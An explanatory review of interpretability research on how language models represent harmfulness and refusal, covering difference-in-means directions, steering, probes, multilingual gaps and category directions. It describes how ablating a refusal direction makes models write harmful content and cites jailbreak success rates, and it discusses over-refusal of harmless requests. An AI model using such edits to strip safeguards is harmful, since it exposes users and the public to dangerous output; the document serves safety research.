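# Is harmfulness represented as one concept or many inside language models?

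## What it means for a model to hold one concept of harm or several

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text that include a good deal of material about poisons, fraud and racial abuse. Developers therefore add safety training, a later round of training that rewards a model for refusing harmful requests. Most of the time, the trained model will explain how to bake bread but refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It is much less clear what the training changes inside the model. The model may end up with something like a general concept of harm that covers bombs, slurs and stolen passwords, or with a separate habit for each topic that leads to the same refusal.

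If a model has one general concept of harm, safety training on a few kinds of harm should carry over to kinds that weren't in the training data, but an attacker who disables that concept removes the safeguards against all of them at once. If the model has a separate concept for each kind of harm, an attacker has more to disable, and developers have more to cover in training. Researchers have tried to settle the question by examining the internals of models, mostly ones that anyone can download, because other models rarely give them the access they need.

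### Four requests

Four people message a chatbot. One asks for instructions for a pipe bomb, another asks for a joke at the expense of an ethnic group, and a third asks whether to move a pension into a single stock. The fourth, a programmer, asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a frozen program.

Lists of prohibited content routinely include weapons, hate and some kinds of advice, and it is hard to say what these have in common beyond being on the list. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built the test prompts for *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* from the CatQA taxonomy, which has 11 categories of harm, with subcategories that include weapons, racial hate and personal investment advice. *HarmProfile* (2026), a study of harmful output from leading models, has 15 categories, including weapons, hate and "high-stakes advice".

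At least five properties of text are relevant here. The harmfulness of a request is the likelihood that a good answer would help someone get hurt, cheated or otherwise damaged. The bomb request scores high; the stock question scores lower, and the likeliest victim is the person asking. Dangerous subject matter depends on the topic, not on the consequences of answering. A history student who asks why armies gave up mustard gas raises a dangerous subject, but the request is harmless. Toxicity is abusive language, such as slurs, insults and threats. Someone can ask for a bomb politely, while the ethnic joke is toxic even though nobody will learn anything dangerous from it. Moral wrongness concerns the act itself and covers many acts that aren't dangerous. Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong, for example, but no developer lists it as a hazard. A policy violation breaks the developer's written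 rules. Investment advice is the clearest case, because asking for it isn't immoral, but a company may not want its product to act as an unlicensed adviser.

The Python question has none of these properties. It only contains a word that often turns up in requests that do.

Refusal is something the model does in response to a request, not a property of the request itself. Refusing the Python question is an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a harmless request. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) cites one explanation from earlier work, which is that models rely on lexical shortcuts and respond to the alarming word instead of the request.

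Even refusal takes some care to measure. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to check it for harmful content. They needed both scores because a model can fail to refuse and still produce a harmless or incoherent reply. It is also unclear whether models have any general notion of declining to answer, or whether refusal in a model just means producing certain words, a question that one of the researchers behind the forum post *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately* raised in the comments under it.

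### The researchers' tools

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token: a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B, a common test subject. The residual stream is the running version of this list. Every layer reads from it and adds something back:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

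The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term (a small network inside the layer) transforms the information already at the current token.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers can look at which way the point moves when a request changes from harmless to harmful. A direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions, and it holds for some concepts but fails for others. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

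The choice of concept to look for matters as much as the method. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that had learned the board game Othello. Simple classifiers were only 62 to 75% accurate at reading "black stone" or "white stone" from its activations, but 99% accurate at reading "my stone" or "your stone". The model did represent the board, but by whose stone was where rather than by color. A model might similarly have no clear direction for "harmful" as a dictionary defines it, but a very clear one for "requests of the sort that safety training penalized".

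The usual recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(p)$$

The direction picks up everything that differs on average between the harmful and harmless prompts. If the harmful prompts are all about crime and the harmless ones about cooking, it will partly encode crime. Park and colleagues controlled for topic with matched pairs, such as plans for a hidden indoor cannabis farm and an equally hidden indoor tomato farm. But they kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal still occur together in the data.

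Choosing carefully which token to read from partly remedies this. A chat template wraps every request in a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The last instruction token is the final token of the request itself. The decision token is the last template token before the model starts its reply. Researchers usually take the harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, at the last instruction token. Removing the refusal direction stops refusals, and adding it causes them. Arditi and colleagues searched for this direction among the template tokens.

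Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine typically differs from zero by only about 0.016. A cosine near zero is therefore expected by chance, and a cosine of 0.3 is a substantial overlap even though it looks small.

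A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property off activations. It multiplies the activation by a vector of learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction, $\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see what behaviour changes, and ablation means taking something out to see what behaviour disappears. For a direction $r$ with unit-length version $\hat{r}$, the two operations are

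$$h' = h + \alpha r \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot h)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

Two other tools do not start from a pair of contrasting averages. The first, a sparse autoencoder, is a separate network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of features from a large learned dictionary, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, with most of the weights $\alpha_i$ at zero. Researchers do not have to specify harm in advance. But the number of harm features it finds is a poor count of the model's concepts of harm, because the dictionary can split one concept into several entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists splitting, duplicate features and instability between training runs among the method's known failings.

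Weight pruning works on the model's permanent parameters instead of its passing activations. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, gave every weight $W$ a score,

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model finds a given harmful answer likely. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. They deleted the weights with strongly negative scores, sparing any that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Such an experiment can show that certain weights are necessary for a behaviour. It cannot show that they are sufficient, and in fact a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

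### Three questions that run together

Researchers can ask whether a property is readable from a model's activations, whether it is readable from the same direction as another property, and whether changing that direction changes the same behaviour. These are separate questions, but people can easily mistake a yes to one for a yes to all three.

The weakest evidence that a model holds a concept is that a probe can read it from the model's activations. An accurate probe shows only that the information is present, because an activation can contain leftover information that no later layer uses. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a case among tool-using AI agents in which a probe scored 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%, yet the agents failed to act on the information the probe could read. Barez and colleagues therefore call something a feature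 only if it predicts the concept and also affects what the model does.

Another problem with comparing directions is that two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. In one multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the signal for harm appears in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies a refusal builds up in the late ones, and the cosine between the two never exceeds 0.10. Harm detection could still influence refusal through the layers in between. Park and colleagues observed a similar effect when they added a direction at right angles to general harmfulness at one layer. In most cases, the activations at later layers moved towards general harmfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues test whether two directions are independent by intervening on one and measuring the effect on the other, rather than relying on the angle between them.

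Nor does the best direction for reading have to be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a sliding scale of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} r$$

where $\Sigma_W$ records how activations vary within each class. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the plain difference in means, and a small one corrects heavily for that variation. Suppose prompts of both kinds differ a lot in length, and length shifts the activations along a line that overlaps with harm. A probe does better if it tilts away from that line, whereas a push does better if it goes more or less straight from one average to the other. They compared directions at a fixed amount of disturbance to unrelated text, so that no direction could win by simply shaking the model harder. For truthfulness and sentiment, in three models, steering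 favoured directions closer to the difference in means than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They did not test harm, but work on harm reuses directions for both jobs in just the same way.

A failed ablation is ambiguous too. If a model still refuses after researchers remove a direction, the direction may be irrelevant to refusal, or the model may represent the same information somewhere else.

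*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and disputes that these directions represent concepts such as safety at all. On its account, probing and steering in question answering track how the model spreads probability over possible answers. A direction looks like a safety direction when the labels "safe" and "unsafe" line up with that spread, and its effect can reverse when the labels and the spread conflict. If this is right, the experiments would still be useful, but they would be counting patterns in answer probabilities rather than concepts of harm.

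Research from 2023 and 2024 often treated the refusal direction as the model's measure of harm. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, described it as "a linear predictor of input harmfulness", and in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues still used the name "harmfulness direction" for a vector computed the same way. This is understandable, because when a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt in the data and answers nearly every harmless one, the difference in means could be labelled either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, were among those who pointed out that treating the two as the same was an assumption and tested it.

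### Four possible answers

The simplest possibility is that all categories of harm share one direction. The differences in means for malware, hate speech and fraud would then point nearly the same way, and the categories would differ only in how far along that direction they lie.

Alternatively, there could be a shared core plus parts specific to each category. Park and colleagues give this a precise form. They take the direction $v_c$ for one category and the general direction $v_g$ from prompts pooled across all categories, and subtract the overlap:

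$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

The category residual is what remains of a category's direction after the pooled direction is removed. If there were only one shared direction, every residual would be close to zero. Each category's direction must overlap somewhat with the pooled direction, because the pool includes that category. Even eleven directions of equal length, all at right angles to one another, would each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.30, with their average. Evidence for a real shared core therefore requires cosines above that figure, or a comparison of the categories with each other.

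Alternatively, the model might have a region of several directions in which any direction, or any mixture of them, has the same effect. These directions need not correspond to types of harm. Wollschläger and colleagues describe such regions, which they call cones, for refusal. Finally, the representations might be unrelated, with "harm" being a word that people apply to a collection of things the model handles separately.

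These answers lead to different predictions in three practical areas. The first is training that makes a model safer or less safe, including emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that sometimes appears after developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on narrow harmful data. The second is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities. The third covers jailbreaks, which are inputs or changes that get a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request, and the monitors meant to detect them.

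| If harm is... | Training on one category | Unlearning one category | Attacks and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| one shared direction | spreads to all the others, over-refusal and misalignment included | is hard to do through that direction without affecting the rest | one edit disables every kind of caution; one probe covers everything |
| a shared core with category parts | spreads partway, furthest where a category depends on the core | can work if the edit stays within the category's own part | an attack on the core weakens all categories but may leave remnants; a general probe misses some cases |
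| a region of directions with the same effect | spreads, though hardening one direction may leave others exposed | fails if the edit removes only one direction | an attack has to suppress several directions; a probe on one can miss activity in another |
| unrelated representations | stays where it is | leaves the other categories alone | each category needs its own attack and its own probe |

The unlearning column needs the most caution, because knowing how to culture a pathogen is different from classing a request for instructions as harmful. A model could have a single concept of harm and still store its dangerous knowledge in many separate places. Narrow unlearning would then succeed, but its success would be weak evidence about whether the model has one concept of harm or several.

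The answer may differ between parts of a model. Orgad and colleagues treat recognising a harmful request and writing a harmful reply as separate abilities, and either could be unified while the other is not. In their forum post, Zhao and colleagues propose that refusal is represented in much the same way across topics, while harmfulness varies more between categories. They suggest this may partly explain why fine-tuning a model to accept one kind of unsafe request can break its safety training across categories.

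## Steering experiments that test whether harmfulness and refusal are the same direction

In the first experiments, Arditi and colleagues searched 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, for a single direction in each model that controls whether it refuses. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the mean activations for the two sets at every layer and template token. Each difference was a candidate direction. They tested the candidates on a few dozen other prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little effect on anything else.

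In the main test, the unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and write unsafe replies. Llama-3-8B, for example, originally refused to write a defamatory article about a US president's supposed heroin addiction, but wrote one after the direction was removed. Adding the direction made the models refuse 100 harmless instructions that they normally answer. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

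*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding. The researchers repeated the removal on twelve small models with one billion parameters each. On average, the share of plainly harmful prompts that the models didn't refuse rose from 26% to 94%, while removing a random direction changed it by at most 2.5 percentage points.

But removing one direction doesn't always remove all of a model's refusals. Arditi and colleagues made the removal permanent and tested the altered models on a standard set of harmful requests. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, given before the conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default one. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, though its wording didn't seem to explain the whole difference. Qwen 7B showed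 no such drop.

These results don't settle whether the direction represents harm or refusal. In one of Arditi and colleagues' examples, adding the direction made Gemma 7B decline to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The model may have come to represent yoga as harmful, or the direction may only have made it start refusing, after which it gave the kind of reason that refusals usually give.

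### Reading two tokens instead of one

Zhao and colleagues found that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when they deleted the template tokens that follow the user's request. The request was unchanged, so at least some of the refusal seemed to form while the model was processing the template. They therefore compared the activations at the last instruction token and the decision token, since the model has the whole request available at both.

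The experiments used versions of Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2, with plainly worded requests sorted into four groups. In two groups, the model behaves as its developers intended, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Harmfulness and refusal always go together in these groups, so comparing them can't show whether the model represents the two separately. In the other two groups, the model makes mistakes, answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, which allows harmfulness to be distinguished from refusal.

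Zhao and colleagues used the well-behaved groups to fix two cluster centres, then checked which centre each mistake was closer to. One version of their measure is

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the centre of a cluster. A high score means that the activation $h$ resembles those of harmful requests that the model refused.

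At the last instruction token, the models' mistakes grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the models went on to answer were closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that they went on to refuse were closer to the other harmless ones. At the decision token, the mistakes grouped by whether the model answered or refused. Results at neighbouring tokens were less consistent, and the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model.

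Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the pattern at the decision token. A model that answers a harmful request may have misjudged it as harmless. The decision token could then still encode a judgment about harm, but an incorrect one, and the mistakes would cluster in the same way. Clustering activations can't rule this out.

### The reply-inversion test

In Llama2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction is around 0.1, yet adding either direction to harmless requests makes the tested models refuse them. The low similarity therefore doesn't show that the two directions have different effects on the model, because the harmfulness direction might just be a second way to trigger refusal.

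Zhao and colleagues designed a reply-inversion test in which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to opposite replies. They reworded a request as a statement, such as "User wants to make a cake", and followed it with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so a harmful request, which normally gets a negative reply, should get an affirmative one. Steering with a direction that represents harm should push the model towards "Certainly", while steering with one that merely produces refusing words should push it towards "No".

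| Request in the question | Answer without steering | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The cake question is weak evidence about the refusal direction because the model was going to answer "No" anyway, so adding the direction may have had no effect. The bomb question is more informative because if the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely, but the answer switched to "No".

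The evidence about the harmfulness direction is stronger. Adding it to a plain request for a cake recipe makes the model refuse, and adding it to the question about the cake makes the model answer "Certainly". A direction that only promoted refusing words, or only promoted agreement, couldn't produce both replies. The natural explanation is that the direction changes how the model represents the request, and that both replies depend on this representation. The test doesn't establish that the direction represents harmfulness, though, because a direction for dangerous subject matter would probably also push the answer towards "Certainly".

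A reader of the researchers' forum post objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a refusal would decline to answer it. If adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", the reader argued, then the direction has failed to produce a refusal and may not control refusal. One of the researchers replied that the name describes what the direction does, because it leads the model to output words with a refusing sense, and the context determines which words. Without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", the researcher expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

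That reply is a large concession, because a model that answers "No" to the bomb question is calling the bomb harmless, which is odd if the direction stands for caution. But the objection is about what to call the refusal direction. It doesn't weaken the case that the two directions differ, because a direction for harm wouldn't have made the model answer "No" either.

Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for each category of risk, and from these they proposed that harmfulness varies more between categories than refusal does. If they are right, the fact that a single refusal edit works across bombs, fraud and hate speech is little evidence about whether the model has a single concept of harm. The categories could have quite different representations that all lead to the same refusal.

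Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful instructions. They found that the harm reading at the last instruction token changed little, even though the models' behaviour had reversed. For this reason, they built a monitor, Latent Guard, that uses the harm reading instead of refusal.

### Repeating the test at matched strength

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar inversion test on newer models. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. This looked like a partial success in both models.

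The result for Llama did not hold up under a stricter test. A strong enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model's answers, so a fair test must compare the harm direction with a random direction of the same length. In that comparison, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. The size of the push can also hide a real effect, as it did in an earlier version of the test that found none.

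One failure in Llama-3.1-8B means that the effect may not be general and that the inversion test needs a matched random control before anyone can draw strong conclusions from it. The failure doesn't overturn the results from Llama2 and Llama3, which are different models.

The low cosine between the two directions is also less solid than it looks, because they can appear almost unrelated or almost identical depending on where one measures them. Reblitz-Richardson examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The harm direction at the last instruction token separates harmful from harmless requests, with the two averages about five standard deviations apart, and its cosine with a refusal direction from further downstream is 0.16. When both directions are taken at the instruction token, their cosine is 0.98 after rescaling, largely because they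 come from overlapping sets of prompts. Within the written reasoning, the cosine is 0.49.

A more direct test measures how much of a refusal depends on the harm direction. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests, copied part of the model's internal state from one to the other, and recorded how far this moved the model towards or away from refusing. Copying only the component along the harm direction reproduced 33% of the full effect in OLMo-3-7B, 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. The samples are small, with 42 pairs for OLMo and 19 for Qwen. Still, the results suggest that harmfulness and refusal are related but distinct, because the harm direction accounts for a substantial part of the effect in all three models but less than half in OLMo and Qwen.

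OLMo-3's developers also released versions from different stages of training, which makes it possible to study where the refusal direction comes from. Reblitz-Richardson computed the same contrast before and after the final stages that turn the model into a chatbot. The two directions had a cosine of 0.155, about twice what a comparable random direction would give. Over the last part of pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), the early direction stabilized without getting any closer to the eventual refusal direction. So the refusal direction in this model comes mostly from later training, unlike the model's moral representations, which were already in place. The model could therefore have learned a concept of harm before it learned the refusals that depend on it, although this experiment didn't trace the harm direction.

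### Languages in which models detect harm but don't refuse

Chatbots often answer harmful requests in Bengali or Swahili that they would refuse in English. The model may not recognize the harm in a language it saw less of in training, or it may recognize the harm but fail to refuse. The second possibility would be good evidence that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, and researchers have tested it in two studies.

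The first study, *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. In this model, the harm and refusal directions are nearly at right angles, and the harm direction is almost the same in every language the researchers tried. At a middle layer, the cosine similarity between harm directions is about 0.95 for pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 for English and an Indian language. The researchers computed these directions from harmful prompts and harmless versions of the same prompts, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain the result.

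They then selected harmful prompts in Indian languages that the model had answered when it should have refused, and added the harm direction at every step of its reply. The model now refused 65% of these prompts, along with 4% of the harmless prompts that got the same treatment. When they added a random direction of equal length instead, the model refused only about 13% of the harmful prompts, so the size of the added vector can't account for most of the effect.

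Adding the harm direction just once raised the likelihood of refusing words only briefly, and it fell back within about two layers. Refusal in this model seems to build up over the course of a reply instead of following from a single reading of the request. The model is a reasoning model, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* cautions that models that answer immediately may work differently.

The direction for refusal was much less effective than the direction for harm. When the researchers compared replies that refused with replies that complied and added the difference, they got at most one refusal in five attempts, which is a very small sample. This is almost the reverse of what Arditi and colleagues found, but they had searched many candidate directions for the one that worked best, whereas this direction came straight from a comparison of replies.

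*Decided Upstream, Written Late* concludes that the weaker safeguards in Indian languages do not come from a failure to detect harm. That may be slightly too strong, because the gap between the average harmful and harmless prompt was 37.4 units in English but 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. The harm signal points the same way in those languages but is a good deal weaker.

The other study, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), focuses on weak signals. It tested three models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten languages with a lot of online text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. They rarely refused harmless prompts in either group.

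Aziz and colleagues computed a direction from the ten well-resourced languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. The model's activations therefore contained information about harmfulness even in languages where it seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in the poorly resourced languages, and fewer of them reached the range in which the model usually refuses. Adding more of the direction restored many of the missing refusals, and these languages needed a larger addition than English did.

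The direction in this result is different from Zhao and colleagues', so the result supports them less than it appears to. Aziz and colleagues call it a harmfulness direction, but they read it at the final token of the prompt, and it behaves like Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. At the best layer, removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. A single signal for both harm and refusal could produce the result if the model refuses only when the signal passes a threshold and the signal is weaker in Yoruba than in English.

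However, a single threshold does not easily explain some of the remaining cases. Aziz and colleagues built a system that classifies each prompt and adds the direction if the prompt looks harmful. The models still answered some harmful prompts. In Gemma, the classifier had missed nearly all of these prompts. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 68% of them, and the model answered even though the system had added the direction. A weak signal along this direction therefore does not explain why Qwen answered those prompts.

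### How the request ends

The most serious problem for the harmfulness direction comes from a study by Chang and colleagues, who wanted to know whether models trained in the same way have the same weaknesses. They gave the same safety training to 75 one-billion-parameter base models, which came from three separate training runs on each of 25 data mixtures. They mainly studied the refusal direction, but for comparison they also computed a harm direction at the last instruction token, following Zhao and colleagues.

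The harm readings agreed suspiciously well. For 21 of the 25 data mixtures, models from separate training runs gave readings that correlated at about 0.99 across prompts. Chang and colleagues then checked how much of the variation in those readings came down to which token the request ended with:

$$\eta^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variation among requests that end in the same token}}{\text{variation among all requests}}$$

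In 71 of the 75 runs, the final token explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the reading, so the direction was almost entirely a detector of final tokens. In the other four runs, the final token explained only 3 to 5% of the variation, and what the direction detected is unknown.

A likely cause is an unintended difference in how the harmful and harmless instructions end. Of the instructions that Chang and colleagues used to compute the direction, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The rest presumably ended in punctuation. The direction is a difference in means taken at the last instruction token, so it will include this difference in endings.

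When Chang and colleagues compared only requests that end in the same token, harm readings from separate training runs still correlated at 0.74, about as well as readings along the refusal direction. So the models share some information along the harm direction beyond the final token, though it accounts for only a few percent of the variation and could be harm or something else that differs between the prompts. When a prompt's harm reading differed between two models, the difference hardly helped predict which model would refuse it. Differences along the refusal direction predicted this much better, with a correlation of about 0.58.

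The problem also affects the refusal direction. The final token of the request explained between 19 and 57% of the variation in its readings, even though Chang and colleagues took these at the decision token, which is the same for every prompt. But correcting for the final token left the connection between the readings and behaviour intact.

If the same accident affected the prompts that Zhao and colleagues used, it could produce several of their findings even if the model didn't represent harm. Harmful requests that the model answered would cluster with those it refused, because both tend to end the same way. Fine-tuning the model to comply wouldn't change the reading, since the training doesn't change how the requests end. The harmfulness direction would have a low cosine with the refusal direction, and it might vary by risk category if the prompts for one category are phrased as questions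 and those for another as commands.

This result is a reason to recheck the larger models, but it doesn't prove that the same thing happened in them. Chang and colleagues tested small models and took these readings at layer 13 of 16, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged over middle layers when they compared neighbouring tokens. Four of the 75 runs also show that the final token doesn't always dominate.

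The reply-inversion result is harder to explain by a difference in final tokens, because a direction that encoded only the difference between a word and a full stop would not obviously turn "No" into "Certainly" when the question is whether a cake could cause harm. The steering results in Sarvam-30B are also harder to explain this way, since the prompts were matched and a random direction had much less effect. The evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate therefore comes mainly from steering, and it is positive for some models and negative for Llama-3.1-8B under the stricter control. The clustering results can't add much until someone repeats the experiment with harmful and harmless requests that end in the same token.

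## Probes and category directions that test whether different harms share a representation

A single harmfulness direction is usually computed from a mixture of harmful prompts, so it may be an average of several distinct representations. Steering with it therefore can't show whether a model represents malware and racial hate in the same way. To test this, researchers have computed a separate direction for each kind of harm and compared them.

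### Fifty-five probes that point nearly the same way

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each subcategory in the CatQA taxonomy, such as weapons, employment scams and tax planning. Each probe learned to distinguish 10 harmful prompts in its subcategory from 10 ordinary instructions. All the probes shared one baseline of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general collection of requests. The main experiments used the attention output instead of the residual stream because the probes performed slightly better there.

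The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out data from the same sources, but each probe had only 20 prompts, so the held-out sets were small. For a harder test, Shah and colleagues combined the probes into one detector, which used the highest of the 55 scores, and ran it on 100 harmful requests from another dataset and 100 school maths problems. Its accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

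They then asked how many dimensions the 55 probes really occupy. Put the probes' weight vectors side by side in a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular axes and gives each a number $\sigma_k$, largest first. The square of $\sigma_k$ measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along axis $k$. The effective rank is the smallest number of axes that accounts for a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the total:

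$$K = \min\left\{ m : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55}\sigma_k^2} \ge \tau \right\}$$

With $\tau$ at 0.95, the effective rank was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last, which is a very high degree of overlap. If all 55 vectors had the same length and the same cosine $c$ with one another, the first axis would account for $(1 + 54c)/55$ of the total, so reaching 95% would require a cosine of about 0.95. Even the probes for weapons and tax planning would then be nearly identical. Qwen2-7B showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

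Several of Shah and colleagues' other results count against the obvious interpretation that the model has one direction for harm. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. If one direction held all the information about harm, the new probes should have failed, but they were still about 87% accurate. Their directions also lay close to a single axis, at right angles to the first set.

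In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) ran a similar test on four small chat models and got a different result. The test used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Directions in these models had an AUC of about 0.98 before the removal. Afterwards, the best new direction averaged 0.60, and in two of the models it did hardly better than guessing.

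The two studies may disagree because they removed different directions. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means, which makes the harmful and harmless averages coincide and leaves little signal for a new linear probe. Shah and colleagues removed the weight vector of a trained probe. That vector usually differs in direction from the difference in means, so removing it leaves part of that difference for the next probe to detect. The success of probes trained after this removal is therefore weaker evidence for a second harm direction than it seems.

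When Shah and colleagues removed all 55 directions from Llama at five layers, the share of safe replies to 100 harmful requests rose only from 89% to 91%. The model should have refused less often if it needed these directions to recognize harm, and most of the remaining unsafe replies should have disappeared if it needed them to write harmful text. Neither happened, so the probes may have found information that the model barely uses.

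Pushing the activations along the main axis had a larger effect. At high strengths, it made all of Llama's replies safe, slightly reduced the model's general ability, and cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without the push. Shah and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in Llama came from the axis's relation to harm.

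The probes also responded to some words with no obvious link to harm. Shah and colleagues ran them on a collection of web text and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each of several subcategories. The lists for weapons and data theft share nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". A sentence about a chef sharpening "cooking weapons" before a competition scored 0.92 out of 1 for harm, and one about a documentary on Prohibition scored 0.88 because it contained the word "illegal".

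The small differences between the probes did not follow the categories either. Shah and colleagues grouped the probes' weight vectors with a clustering algorithm and compared the groups with CatQA's broader categories. The average score was 0.0003, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance.

### What a shared baseline does to similarity

Using the same harmless prompts for every category makes the category directions look more alike than they are. Suppose activations had only three dimensions, with fraud prompts averaging (8, 2, 0) and malware prompts averaging (8, 0, 2). If the generic harmless prompts average (0, 0, 0), subtracting them changes nothing, and the cosine between the two directions is

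$$\frac{8 \cdot 8 + 2 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{68}\,\sqrt{68}} = \frac{64}{68} \approx 0.94$$

If we instead compare against harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in subject and phrasing, and these average (8, 0, 0), the differences become (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and their cosine is 0. The large first coordinate had made the two directions look almost identical, but it reflected something unrelated to harm that fraud and malware prompts share with harmless questions about bank accounts and software.

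The similarity can remain even with a matched baseline. If the matched harmless prompts averaged (2, 0, 0), the differences would be (6, 2, 0) and (6, 0, 2), with a cosine of 0.90. That would be much better evidence of a shared representation of harm, because subtracting the matched baseline removes similarity that comes from features the harmless prompts share with the harmful ones.

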